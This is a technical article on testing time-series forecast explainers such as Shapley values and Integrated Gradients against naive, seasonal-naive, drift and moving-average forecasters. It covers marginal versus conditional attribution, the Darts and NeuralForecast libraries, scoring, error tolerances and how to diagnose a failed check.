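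The last observation can be a good reference for explaining other forecasters. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an R package that computes Shapley values and has a special function for forecasts. The paper remarks that using the last observations as the reference explains how the forecast deviates from a naive extrapolation. The bottom row of the table illustrates this. The drift forecast is 4.4 above the naive forecast, and all 4.4 is attributed to the first observation, which gives the line its slope. The moving average is 7.67 below the naive forecast because lags 2 and 3 are lower than lag 1.

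In their example, Jullum and colleagues used the sample mean as the reference value. They fitted an autoregressive model with two lags to daily temperatures that averaged 15.3 degrees. In one forecast, lag 1 contributed −5.98 degrees and lag 2 contributed −4.67, so the model predicted 4.65 degrees for the next day. For three days ahead, the contributions shrank to −5.28 and −4.10 as the forecast moved back towards the mean. These contributions explain why the forecast was colder than average, but not why it differed from the latest temperature, which may be what a reader of a forecast most wants to know.

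### Two ways to fill in an absent lag

The second choice is how the explainer fills in an absent lag when other lags are present. It can do so without regard to the lags it keeps, for example by drawing values at random from past windows, which gives marginal or interventional Shapley values. Or it can use values that are likely given the lags it keeps, which gives conditional or observational Shapley values.

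Suppose a naive forecaster receives two lags from a series with a mean of 0 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values. The last value is 2 and the one before it is 1, so the forecast is 2. If we know only that lag 2 is 1, the best prediction for lag 1 is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, assuming that the values follow a normal distribution with constant variance. The expected forecasts are:

| Lags present | Marginal | Conditional |
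|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lag 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ only when lag 2 is present alone. In the marginal column, adding lag 1 raises the forecast by 2 in either order and adding lag 2 never changes the forecast, so the Shapley values are 2 for lag 1 and 0 for lag 2.

In the conditional column, adding lag 1 first raises the forecast by 2, but adding it second raises the forecast by only 1.1, from 0.9 to 2. The average is 1.55. Adding lag 2 first raises the forecast by 0.9 and adding it second doesn't change the forecast, so lag 2 gets an average of 0.45 even though the forecaster never uses it.

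Conditional values can even be negative for the only lag the forecaster uses. If the last value is 1 and the one before it is 3, the forecast is 1, but lag 1 gets −0.35 and lag 2 gets 1.35. The conditional values also depend on which unused lags are included. Suppose the last value is 2 again and we add a third lag, equal to 1 like the second, in a series where lag 3 adds no information about lag 1 beyond what lag 2 provides. The conditional values become 1.415, 0.315 and 0.27, while the marginal values are 2, 0 and 0.

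The word "interventional" has two meanings here. Janzing and colleagues use it for marginal values. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), it means filling in absent inputs according to cause and effect in the data. If earlier values in the series cause later ones, setting lag 2 to 1 shifts the expected value of lag 1 to 0.9, so lag 1 again gets 1.55 and lag 2 gets 0.45. Jullum and colleagues call this version "causal". Their package also offers "asymmetric" values, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Lag 2 must then come first, so it gets 0.9 and lag 1 gets 1.1.

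Anyone who follows the remark about naive extrapolation can run into another problem with the package. According to its manual, *Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the reference through phi0, the prediction when no inputs are known. The package still estimates the other expected forecasts from the training data. In the two-lag case, setting phi0 to the last value, 2, changes only the first row of the table. With marginal filling, lag 1 then gets 1 and lag 2 gets −1, which add up to zero, as they should. To get zero for both lags, the explainer would also have to fill in absent lags with the last value.

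### The dispute over unused inputs

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value as controversial. The dispute goes back to the 2017 paper that introduced KernelSHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with marginal ones. For the naive forecaster above, the definition gives 1.55 and 0.45, while the software's approximation gives 2 and 0.

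Janzing and colleagues argue that the software's calculation was right. They treat a model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. To find an input's effect, we should set that input directly and leave the others alone, even if they usually move together in the outside world. Their main example is effectively a naive forecaster. It returns its first input and doesn't use its second, which always equals the first. The inputs are both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. When they are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional values give each input 0.25, while marginal values give 0.5 to the first and nothing to the second.

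In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object to conditional values because they break the Dummy axiom, the rule that an unused input should get zero credit. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that this matters for fairness, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature its developers had deliberately excluded.

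Sundararajan and Najmi also show how much conditional values depend on the estimation method. One method is to average the model's output over the training examples that match the input on every feature that is present. But if none of the input's values occurs anywhere else in the data, matching on any single feature rules out every other example. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives each feature an equal share. If the naive forecast is 20 above average and the explainer has six lags, each lag gets 3.33, regardless of which lags the forecaster uses. They tried treating close values as matches, which helped, but they could not say how close the values needed to be.

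Defenders of conditional values have a serious objection to marginal ones. Mixing lags from different windows can create a history that could never occur, such as an electricity load that jumps from its night-time low to its daytime peak within an hour. Jullum and colleagues say a model's output for inputs so unlike its training data has little practical relevance. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports experiments on the problem and calls them "compelling evidence" against filling in inputs this way.

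*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* goes further and says that assuming independent inputs may give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. A linear model can't behave erratically on unusual inputs, so here the disagreement must be about what an explanation is for. Marginal values measure how the forecast changes when somebody changes an input, while conditional values measure what an observer learns about the forecast from being told an input's value. For example, someone who cannot see lag 1 but is told that lag 2 is 1 learns to expect a forecast of about 0.9.

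Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and give an example of each.

The first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. This shows which ranking would help an applicant who wants a different decision from that model. The result was predictable, though, because a feature's marginal value in such a model is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to its average.

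In the second example, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. A researcher deciding which genes to test next uses the model only to study the biology.

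Even in this example, a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal values from the Python package shap with conditional values from shapr in experiments on linear models. The marginal values had smaller errors, but the errors were measured against each input's weight times its distance from its mean, which Chen and colleagues give as the formula for marginal values. The experiments therefore show how much the two kinds of value can differ but can't show which is right.

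### Which standard suits a test of the model's logic

A test with a naive forecaster checks whether the explainer can identify the input that the formula uses, so the marginal answer is the right standard. It assigns zero to lag 2 because the forecaster doesn't use lag 2, and any other number needs investigating. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that values true to the model are best for most uses where the goal is to explain the model itself.

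The marginal answer key is also more reliable, because we can compute it from just the formula and the reference value. The conditional key also depends on the relationship between every pair of lags, which we have to estimate for real data. If the explainer's output differs from the key, the error might be in that estimate, so we no longer know the correct answer.

The strongest objection to marginal values doesn't apply to this test. Marginal values can create histories that could never occur, and a neural network may behave erratically on them, but a naive forecaster returns the last value whatever comes before it. For example, it forecasts 120 from a history of 3,000, −47 and 120. The objection still applies to the complex model that the explainer will be used on afterwards.

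*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests marginal values for sparse models, which use few of their inputs, and conditional values for data with highly correlated inputs. This rule of thumb doesn't settle the choice for a naive forecaster on an ordinary time series, because the forecaster uses only one input and that input is usually strongly correlated with its neighbours.

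An explainer designed to compute conditional values should still be scored against the conditional answer. On a simulated series with a known correlation of 0.9, it should return 1.55 and 0.45 in the two-lag case, and 2 and 0 would be wrong. The earlier brewery example, in which lag 4 wrongly received +3, specified a fixed reference of 40 for every lag. Without it, some credit for lag 4 could have been correct, because past values from other quarters help to predict the latest one.

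Jullum and colleagues reviewed the main software packages and found that almost all of them compute only marginal values. One exception is a variant of TreeSHAP that is meant to compute conditional values, but they say it is often severely biased. Their own package focuses on conditional values, though its manual lists an "independence" option that ignores the relationships between inputs.

The manual also shows that the forecasting function puts all lags of a series into one group by default. The group then gets the whole contribution, so a tester has to switch the grouping off to check with a naive forecaster whether the explainer attributes the contribution to the right lag.

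### A ground truth taken from the data

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) chose the other standard in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. Their model, SHAPformer, forecasts the next week of hourly values from the previous week and from inputs such as the calendar and the weather. During training, they hid each past day and each other input at random half the time. The model therefore learned to forecast with inputs missing, so an explainer can leave an input out without filling in a value.

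To check the explanations, they created an artificial series of electricity loads from known rules. The load depended on the hour, the weekday, holidays, the month and a multiplier, and the inputs also included two columns of pure noise. For ground truth, they calculated Shapley values for these rules, not for any forecasting model. They used the conditional approach to fill in absent inputs, generating 1,000 replacements that were consistent with the inputs still present. For example, if the past week's load was present, they did not change that week's calendar, because it can be inferred from the load.

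The later version of *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) reports how far each method was from this ground truth. The first error in the table is the error in each input's share of the total importance, in percentage points. The second is the average error in individual explanations, in the units of the artificial load.

| Method | Model it explained | Importance error | Individual error |
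|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| WindowSHAP | Ordinary Transformer | 5.41 | 0.049 |
| PermutationSHAP | Ordinary Transformer | 7.98 | 0.056 |
| KernelSHAP | Ordinary Transformer | 11.09 | 0.063 |

PermutationSHAP, which the 2025 version calls the Permutation Explainer, is a widely used form of Shapley sampling. Its error was almost five times SHAPformer's, but the comparison changes several things at once, so the larger error doesn't necessarily mean that PermutationSHAP explained its model badly.

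PermutationSHAP explained the ordinary Transformer rather than SHAPformer. The two models were about equally accurate, but models can reach the same accuracy by relying on different inputs. Hertel and colleagues make this point about real electricity data, where SHAPformer gave most credit to the past load and the methods applied to the ordinary Transformer gave more to the hour and the weekday. They say a forecasting model could reasonably use either the past load or the calendar inputs.

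It also filled in absent inputs independently, so it estimated marginal values while the ground truth was conditional. Even a perfect calculation would not have matched the ground truth, just as marginal values of 2 and 0 differ from conditional values of 1.55 and 0.45. WindowSHAP replaced whole days of load together, which made the filled-in histories more realistic, and its error was 2.57 points lower. Both methods explained the same Transformer, so the difference can't come from the model.

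Part of the error may be a real shortcoming. PermutationSHAP was so slow that Hertel and colleagues used only two random orders per explanation when computing these importance figures. Two orders are enough for a naive forecaster because it is a weighted sum, but a Transformer isn't, so the estimates for it could be far from the values that more orders would give.

The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had learned other patterns, an explanation true to that model would deviate from their ground truth. They also argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. The close match supports the claim about the data, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about the model, because the ground truth was calculated without one.

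Hertel and colleagues used a seasonal-naive forecaster, which repeats the value from one week (168 hours) earlier, as an accuracy benchmark. They could also have tested PermutationSHAP on it. For each hour of the forecast, the correct marginal attribution gives all the credit to the same hour of the previous week and none to the calendar, the multiplier or the noise. Any other attribution would have been an error by PermutationSHAP's own standard.

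## Setting up and scoring the check

Checking an explainer against a simple forecaster takes seven steps:

1. Write the forecaster in a form that the explainer accepts, and confirm that it makes the right forecasts.
2. Choose the series and the input windows.
3. Fix the reference values.
4. Work out the correct attribution from the forecaster's formula.
5. Run the explainer with the settings intended for the complex model.
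6. Compare its output with the correct attribution, lag by lag.
7. Repeat with new random seeds, then with the other forecasters.

Steps 3 and 4 should come before step 5, because someone who has already seen the output can often find a reference value, or a way of counting lags, that makes it look right.

### Why one forecaster is not enough

An explainer that always assigns the whole contribution to the last observation passes a test on the naive forecaster perfectly but fails on the seasonal-naive forecaster. On the example series (98, 104, 101, 107, 110, 120), with a reference value of 100 and a period of 4, it would assign the contribution of 1 to lag 1 instead of lag 4.

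A less crude explainer might find the most important lag, wherever it is, and attribute the whole forecast to it. This explainer would pass both tests, because each forecast depends on a single lag. It would fail on the moving-average forecaster with k = 3, where it would attribute all 12.33 to lag 1, although the correct contributions of lags 1 to 3 are 6.67, 3.33 and 2.33.

Unlike the other three forecasters, the drift forecaster has a negative weight. Suppose an explainer gets the size of every contribution right but bases the sign only on whether the value is above or below its reference. Its signs will be correct for the other three forecasters. But when the drift forecaster predicts five steps ahead, its first value has a negative weight and lies below its reference, so the correct contribution is +2, and the explainer would return −2.

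The test windows should include values above and below their reference values, because sign errors can otherwise go undetected. An explainer that dropped minus signs would pass the drift test on this series, where both correct contributions are positive. It would fail with a reference value of 90, because the first value then contributes −1.6 one step ahead. It would also fail on the naive forecaster whenever the last observation was below its reference.

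Testing several horizons is worthwhile only with forecasters whose correct attribution changes with the horizon, such as the seasonal-naive and drift forecasters. The naive and moving-average forecasters have the same correct attribution at every step ahead, so an explainer that confuses one horizon with another will still pass.

### Writing the forecaster so that the explainer accepts it

Some explainers accept almost any model. According to the documentation of the Python package SHAP, its PermutationExplainer, which implements PermutationSHAP, works with any function that turns a table of inputs into outputs. If each row of the table runs from the oldest value to the newest, the naive forecaster is a function that returns the last column.

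Forecasting libraries are stricter because their explainers depend on how a model stores its lags and horizons. A tester therefore has to write the naive rule as a type of model the library supports. One option is a linear regression with a coefficient of 1 on lag 1, coefficients of 0 on all other lags and no constant. Another is a single-layer neural network with the same weights. For a forecast of several steps, the layer needs one row of weights per step. These rows are identical for the naive forecaster. For the seasonal-naive forecaster, the 1 moves to the next more recent lag in each row, then returns to its starting lag when the season repeats.

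Setting these weights by hand is better than training the model, because a regression fitted to a real series might put 0.93 on lag 1 and 0.05 on lag 2, and an explanation that gave lag 2 a little credit would then be correct. Libraries often require a training step, so the tester has to freeze the weights or overwrite them afterwards.

The wrapped forecaster also needs its own test before any explainer runs. An easy mistake is to read the window from the wrong end. On the example series, a naive forecaster with this mistake would predict 98 instead of 120, and a good explainer would then appear to attribute the whole forecast to the wrong lag.

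### ShapExplainer in Darts

Darts is an open-source forecasting library from the company Unit8, and its ShapExplainer class connects forecasters to the SHAP package. According to Darts' *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, the class covers neural networks written in PyTorch and models that follow the scikit-learn library's conventions. The package page for Unit8's *darts 0.46.1* (2026) lists ready-made naive, seasonal, drift and moving-average forecasters, but most of them belong to neither group.

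Support for neural networks is recent. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Dai, Bader and Gysi, 2026) presents it as a new contribution, but Darts' reference page *Shap Explainer for SKLearnModels* still limits the class to the scikit-learn family. A test report should therefore give the version number.

When the naive rule is wrapped as a linear regression, ShapExplainer uses SHAP's linear method by default. According to SHAP, this method uses the same weighted-sum formula as the answer key. The test would still check the lag labels and the reference values, but not the permutation method that Darts uses by default for neural networks. Setting `shap_method` to "permutation" makes the test cover that method.

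Confirming which method ran is also worthwhile, because an older version of the Darts source code ran the linear method when a user asked for "deep" and the permutation method when a user asked for "partition".

For a PyTorch version, Darts' *Global Baseline Models (Naive)* describes a class, GlobalNaiveAggregate, that forecasts the mean of its whole input window. With a window of three values, this is a moving-average forecaster, but it has no unused lags, so the test can't show whether an explainer assigns importance to inputs the forecaster doesn't use. Users can replace the mean with their own function. Returning the window's last value gives a naive forecaster, and averaging the last three values gives a moving-average forecaster, both with as many unused lags as the tester wants. ShapExplainer should accept the class because GlobalNaiveAggregate extends Darts' PyTorch models, but a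 tester should confirm that the two work together before relying on them.

The output length set for this class can change the answer key. If the requested horizon is longer than the output length, Darts feeds each forecast back in as an observation. In the documentation's example, a mean over 60 months gives 29.67 for all three months ahead when the output length is three, but 29.67, 29.89 and 30.11 when it is one. The output length should therefore be at least as long as the horizon.

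Darts names its columns by lag, so `target_lag-1` is the last observation and `target_lag-24` is the value 23 steps before it. Lags are counted back from the first forecast date at every horizon, as in the lag-by-horizon tables above. For a seasonal-naive forecaster with period m, the correct lag at horizon h is m − h + 1, for horizons up to one full season ahead. With hourly data and a daily season, the explanation of the forecast 12 hours ahead should give all the credit to lag 13, the lag the Darts notebook examines at that horizon. Selecting columns by name is safer than by position, because the reference page lists lag 1 first and the notebook's output starts with lag 24.

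Users request horizons counting from 1, but the notebook's heatmap numbers them from 0. The heatmap shows lag 10 peaking at horizon 14, so the peak is at the fifteenth step ahead.

The two main functions, `explain()` and `explain_single()`, return differently arranged arrays. `explain()` covers many forecasts, one horizon at a time. In the notebook, its array has 145 rows, one per forecast start, and 72 columns, made up of 24 lags and 48 calendar inputs. `explain_single()` covers one forecast at all horizons, so its array has 24 rows and the same 72 columns. Date labels in the `explain()` array mark the start of the forecast, so a row labelled midnight at horizon 12 explains the forecast for 11:00. Labels in the `explain_single()` array mark the hour being forecast.

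### The explain function in NeuralForecast

NeuralForecast is a library of neural forecasting models from the company Nixtla. Nixtla's *Explainability for Deep Learning Forecasting Models* describes the library's `explain()` function, which is still in beta and offers five explainers: Integrated Gradients (the default), Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP, LIME and gradient times input. The naive rule has to be a neural network in this library, so the one-layer version is the natural choice.

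The function returns a table of forecasts and a dictionary of arrays. The array for past values has six dimensions. In the tutorial's example its shape is (2, 12, 1, 1, 24, 2), for the two series being explained, the 12 steps ahead, the model's single output series, its single type of output, the 24 past values, and two attributions for each past value. One attribution is for the value itself, and the other is for a mask that marks whether the value was available. The tutorial adds the two together before plotting. A tester should look at them separately first, because the naive rule ignores the mask, so the mask's attribution should be zero.

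Horizon index 0 means one step ahead. The order of the past values is less clear. The tutorial labels position 0 of the past values "y_lag1", which would make it the last observation. But it labels another array, for an input whose future is known, from the oldest date to the newest. If the past values follow the same order, position 0 is lag 24 and the tutorial's labels for them are backwards. One run with a naive forecaster settles this, because all the credit should appear at position 0 if the labels are right and at position 23 if they are backwards.

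The check can also reveal the reference value. Nixtla's default for Integrated Gradients is an input of all zeros, but if the model scales each window, the zeros may be scaled values. In the tutorial, the network forecasts 412.8 airline passengers (in thousands) from a base of 396.1, the forecast at the reference values. A base so far from zero suggests scaling, but a trained network can return anything for an all-zero input. The naive forecaster's base is the reference value of lag 1, so it will be 0 if the zeros are in the original units and near the middle of the window's values if they are in scaled units.

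The weights in each simple rule add up to 1, so scaling doesn't change the forecasts, and comparing forecasts won't reveal the scaling. Nixtla warns that the `local_scaler_type` option leaves attributions in scaled units, so they no longer add up to the forecast. The alternative, `scaler_type`, converts them back.

Here are the main differences between the two libraries:

| | ShapExplainer (Darts) | explain() (NeuralForecast) |
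|---|---|---|
| Default method | Linear for linear regression, permutation for neural networks | Integrated Gradients |
| Default reference | Windows from the training series | Zero for every input |
| One step ahead | Horizon 1 (0 on the heatmap) | Index 0 |
| Last observation | Column ending in `target_lag-1` | Position 0 by the tutorial's labels, the last position if the array runs forward in time |
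| Shape for one series | One row per forecast or per horizon, one column per input | Separate arrays for past values and other inputs |

### Series, windows and reference values

The test should use the same series and window length as the complex model. With a window of 24 lags, the explainer could wrongly credit any of 23 lags that the naive forecaster ignores, while a window of two leaves only one. A second series of independent random numbers is also useful. When the lags are independent, the correct marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal, so an explainer that passes on this series but fails on the real one probably handles related lags differently than the tester assumed.

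The forecaster must also use only values inside the explainer's window. Darts' *Baseline Models* defines the library's drift forecaster as a line from the first point of the whole training series, which may be years before the earliest lag in that window. The test version should start its line at the first value in the window.

Some windows are not useful tests, because the one lag the forecaster uses is so close to its reference value that an explainer returning only zeros would pass. The tester should drop these windows by a rule chosen in advance, such as requiring the lag's contribution to be at least one standard deviation of the series. Fifty windows that satisfy the rule are plenty for a forecaster with a known formula.

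The answer key is simplest with a single fixed reference value. ShapExplainer instead takes a background series and cuts it into windows, so the answer key should use each lag's average over those windows as its reference value.

### Four scores

The top-lag hit rate is the share of windows in which the explainer gives its largest absolute attribution to the lag that contributes most to the forecast. It is easy to understand and detects credit given to the wrong lag. But an explainer that always gives the right lag 21% of the credit and four others just under 20% each gets a perfect score. For the moving average, a miss is less informative because the top contributor can change from window to window and two lags may be nearly tied.

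A second score measures how much credit goes where none belongs:

share on unused lags = sum of absolute attributions on unused lags ÷ sum of absolute attributions on all lags

In the brewery example, the explainer returned +7 for lag 1 and +3 for lag 4, so the share is 30%. Using absolute values prevents errors from cancelling, such as +3 on one unused lag and −3 on another. The score does not measure whether the explainer divides credit correctly among the lags that the forecaster uses.

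The signed error for each lag, which is the explainer's attribution minus the correct one, covers that case. Its average over windows shows whether the explainer consistently favours some lags, and the largest absolute error in any window can decide whether the explainer passes. In the brewery example, the errors are −3 for lag 1 and +3 for lag 4.

The last score is the sum check, which tests whether the base plus all the attributions equals the forecast. The explainer passes because those brewery errors add up to zero. Any other explainer that moved credit between lags without changing the total would also pass. If NeuralForecast's lag labels are backwards, every attribution in the tutorial's plot has the wrong label, but the tutorial's own sum check would still pass.

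Many explainers always pass the sum check, even when they are wrong in other ways. SHAP's permutation method, for example, guarantees the right total by construction. Other software corrects the total afterwards. One R package has an option to do this because its default method doesn't guarantee the right total, according to its release notes on R-universe.

With a strict tolerance, the check is still useful for finding a forgotten input or attributions in the wrong units. The NeuralForecast tutorial accepts a difference of up to 0.1% of the forecast. That is about 0.41 for a forecast of 412.8, but the attributions add up to only 16.7, so the check allows an error of about 2.5% of their total.

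Rank correlation, a popular way to compare two attributions, works badly for the naive forecaster because the correct attribution has one nonzero value and all the others tie at zero. Suppose an explainer gives lag 1 its full 20 and each of the other 23 lags a different rounding error, around a billionth. The rounding errors break the 23-way tie, so Spearman's rank correlation with the correct attribution is only 0.35. The correlation would be the same if the explainer gave lag 1 a value of 5 and the others different values between 4 and 4.9, because the order would be the same. Ranking lag 1 second would lower it only to 0.32.

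If there are n lags, with the right one ranked first and no ties among the others, the correlation is the square root of 3/(n + 1). A nearly perfect explainer therefore scores lower on longer windows. Rounding tiny attributions to zero restores a correlation of 1, but the score then depends heavily on the tester's cut-off.

### How much error to allow

With a fixed reference value, Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling with a single permutation are both exact for a weighted-sum forecaster, as shown earlier. According to SHAP, going through the inputs once forwards and once backwards is exact even for models in which pairs of inputs interact. For values around 100, a tolerance of 0.001 leaves ample room for rounding. If changing the seed changes the results by more than that, something in the setup is random that should not be.

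A random background sample brings in real sampling error. The naive forecaster's correct contribution is the last observation minus the average of lag 1 over all possible background windows, but the explainer uses the average over its n sampled windows. If lag 1 has a standard deviation of s across windows, then:

typical error ≈ s ÷ √n

With s = 10 and n = 100, the typical error is 1. If the true average is 100 and the last observation is 120, the explainer will return between 19 and 21 in about two thirds of runs. A tolerance of 2 would wrongly fail about one run in 20, and a tolerance of 3 about one in 370. For other weighted sums, the typical error is multiplied by the size of each lag's weight, so it is 0.33 for each lag of the three-value moving average.

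More permutations don't reduce this error, because they reuse the same background sample. More test windows don't either, because the sample shifts lag 1's contribution by the same amount in all of them. Quadrupling the background sample halves the error, but SHAP's standard method of filling in absent inputs uses at most 100 background rows unless the user raises the limit. At the default limit, a background of 10,000 windows still gives a typical error of 1.

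Repeating the run with new seeds helps if each seed draws a new background. Averaging over 20 seeds reduces the typical error from 1 to 0.22, so a tolerance of three times that error falls from 3 to 0.67. An explainer that is consistently off by 1 would probably pass any single run but fail when the runs are averaged.

The formula assumes that the explainer draws its windows independently. If it takes 100 consecutive windows from a series in which neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, the typical error is about 4 rather than 1.

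A stricter test avoids the problem by taking the average from the background sample that the explainer used, so the tolerance can go back to 0.001. The R package kernelshap illustrates why this works. According to CRAN, the public archive of R packages, kernelshap's permutation and kernel methods match its method for additive models if the background is the full training data.

The tolerance for unused lags should stay at 0.001 even when the background is random. An unused lag has a weight of zero, so background error can't affect its contribution. A contribution of 0.5 on lag 4 of a naive forecaster is therefore a fault, while an error of 0.5 on lag 1 may come from the random background.

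LIME needs separate treatment because its results vary randomly and its settings can shrink the coefficients. Running it with 20 or more seeds gives an estimate of its random error, but LIME still fails if the average is not close to the correct answer, even when the results vary little between seeds.

The check takes little compute. SHAP's permutation method needs 2 × (number of inputs + 1) model evaluations per pass for each background row, so 24 lags and 100 background rows require 5,000 forecasts per explanation. A large neural network may take a while to produce that many, but the naive forecaster is fast because it only copies a number.

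### An illustration

Suppose an explainer computes every contribution correctly, then moves a quarter of each older lag's contribution to lag 1, which biases it towards recent values. The table shows its invented output's scores on the two-step-ahead forecast for the example series, with a fixed reference value of 100 and a tolerance of 0.001 for the errors and the sum. The top-lag column covers only this window.

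| Forecaster | Correct contributions | Explainer's output | Top lag | Share on unused lags | Largest error | Sum check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Lag 1: 20 | Lag 1: 20 | Pass | 0%, pass | 0, pass | 120, pass | Pass |
| Seasonal-naive, period 4 | Lag 3: 7 | Lag 1: 1.75; lag 3: 5.25 | Pass | 25%, fail | 1.75, fail | 107, pass | Fail |
| Moving-average, k = 3 | Lags 1 to 3: 6.67, 3.33, 2.33 | Lags 1 to 3: 8.08, 2.50, 1.75 | Pass | 0%, pass | 1.42, fail | 112.33, pass | Fail |
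| Drift | Lag 1: 28; lag 6: 0.8 | Lag 1: 28.2; lag 6: 0.6 | Pass | 0%, pass | 0.2, fail | 128.8, pass | Fail |

The naive forecaster alone would have given this explainer a clean pass, and so would the top-lag and sum checks on all four forecasters.

With a random background of 100 windows and s = 10, the drift error of 0.2 would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The moving average would usually still reveal the fault, because the error on lag 1 averages 1.42 and the tolerance is 1 (three times 0.33). The seasonal-naive forecaster would be the most reliable test, since it doesn't use lag 1 at this horizon and no choice of background can explain a contribution of 1.75 there.

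## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

A failed check can have any of three causes. There may be a software error, either in the explainer's code or in how the tester connected it to the forecaster. The method may work as designed but compute something other than what the tester wanted to know. Or the answer key may be wrong.

The same symptom can have any of three causes. If an explainer gives credit to lags that the naive forecaster doesn't use, the lags may be mislabelled, or the method may fill in absent lags conditionally. And if the program turns the series into differences before forecasting, the spread-out credit may be correct and the answer key wrong.

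The table lists common causes, the pattern each one leaves, and a test that isolates it.

| Cause | Pattern | Test | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag labels shifted | Right amounts, one lag off at every horizon | Seasonal-naive, several horizons | Software error |
| Time reversed | Seasonal-naive peak moves to older lags as the horizon grows | Seasonal-naive, several horizons | Software error |
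| Horizons misaligned | Correct answer for the neighbouring horizon | Seasonal-naive, several horizons | Software error |
| Recursion not traced back | Seasonal-naive peak stays at the same lag | Change a real observation and rerun the whole forecast | Different question |
| Window mean subtracted | Small weights of the opposite sign on all unused lags | Add 10 to every value; the explained output doesn't move | Different question |
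| Inputs are differences | Equal sensitivity to every input | Convert the sensitivities back to lags | Wrong key |
| Attributions in scaled units | Every attribution wrong by the same factor | Divide the output by the key | Different question |
| Sampling noise | Results change with the seed | Use four times as many samples; the error halves | Too few samples |
| Penalty on coefficients | Used lags consistently too close to zero | Set the penalty to zero | Different question |
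| Values sorted into bins | Same attribution for different values | Turn the bins off | Different question |
| Lags grouped | One number for several lags | Put each lag in its own group | Different question |
| Sensitivity reported | Same attribution in every window | Raise the last observation | Different question |
| Absent lags filled in conditionally | Credit on lags that are correlated with the used one | Use a series of independent values | Different question |
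| Error explained, not the forecast | Signs depend on what happened next | Change the outcome and keep the inputs | Different question |

Sampling noise needs no verdict of its own, because more samples remove it.

### Lags and horizons in the wrong place

The seasonal-naive forecaster is the best test for indexing errors, but only if the test covers several horizons. The next table shows where the credit for its forecasts would appear on the example series (98, 104, 101, 107, 110, 120), with a period of 4 and a reference value of 100.

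| | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Lag 4: 1 | Lag 3: 7 | Lag 2: 10 | Lag 1: 20 |
| Lags numbered from 0 | Lag 3: 1 | Lag 2: 7 | Lag 1: 10 | Lag 0: 20 |
| Time reversed | Lag 3: 1 | Lag 4: 7 | Lag 5: 10 | Lag 6: 20 |
| Horizons one step out | Lag 3: 7 | Lag 2: 10 | Lag 1: 20 | Lag 4: 1 |

One step ahead, all three errors attribute the forecast to lag 3. Two steps ahead, the reversed version can be told apart from the others because its peak moves towards older values. The other two errors differ in the size of the first contribution. It is still 1 if only the lag labels are wrong, but if the horizons are misaligned, it is 7, which belongs to the next forecast.

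The sum check also catches misaligned horizons, since 100 + 7 is 107, which doesn't match the forecast of 101. The check works only if the tester calculates the forecast separately, because a program that misaligns the attributions may misalign its own copy of the forecasts too.

The window length also matters. In a window of seven values, lag 4 is in the middle, so reversing time would not change the one-step answer. The naive forecaster reveals a reversal in any window longer than one value, but it does not reveal misaligned horizons.

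Some apparent indexing errors are only differences in numbering. The heatmap in Darts counts horizons from 0, so for hourly data with a daily season, the correct peak at its "horizon 12" is lag 12, not lag 13.

### Forecasts built on earlier forecasts

Some programs feed each forecast back in as an observation, which documentation from TH Köln, a university in Cologne, calls a recursive strategy. At horizon 2, the lag 1 input is therefore the model's first forecast, and the last real observation has moved to lag 2.

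An explainer applied to the naive forecaster's second step attributes 20 to the first forecast and zero to the last real observation, which correctly describes the one-step rule. But the first forecast is a copy of that observation, so an explanation of the two-step forecast in terms of real data should attribute all 20 to the observation.

The moving-average forecaster with k = 3 takes more arithmetic. Two steps ahead, it averages the first forecast, 112.33, with the observations 120 and 110. These three inputs contribute 4.11, 6.67 and 3.33. The 4.11 has to go back to the observations that produced the first forecast. Their one-step contributions were 6.67, 3.33 and 2.33, and a third of each is 2.22, 1.11 and 0.78. The totals match the contributions given earlier for this kind of program:

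- Lag 1: 6.67 + 2.22 = 8.89
- Lag 2: 3.33 + 1.11 = 4.44
- Lag 3: 0.78

For any weighted sum, the rule at horizon 2 is:

weight of real lag i = w₁ × wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁

The first term is the lag's effect through the first forecast, and the second is its direct effect. Later horizons repeat the same substitution.

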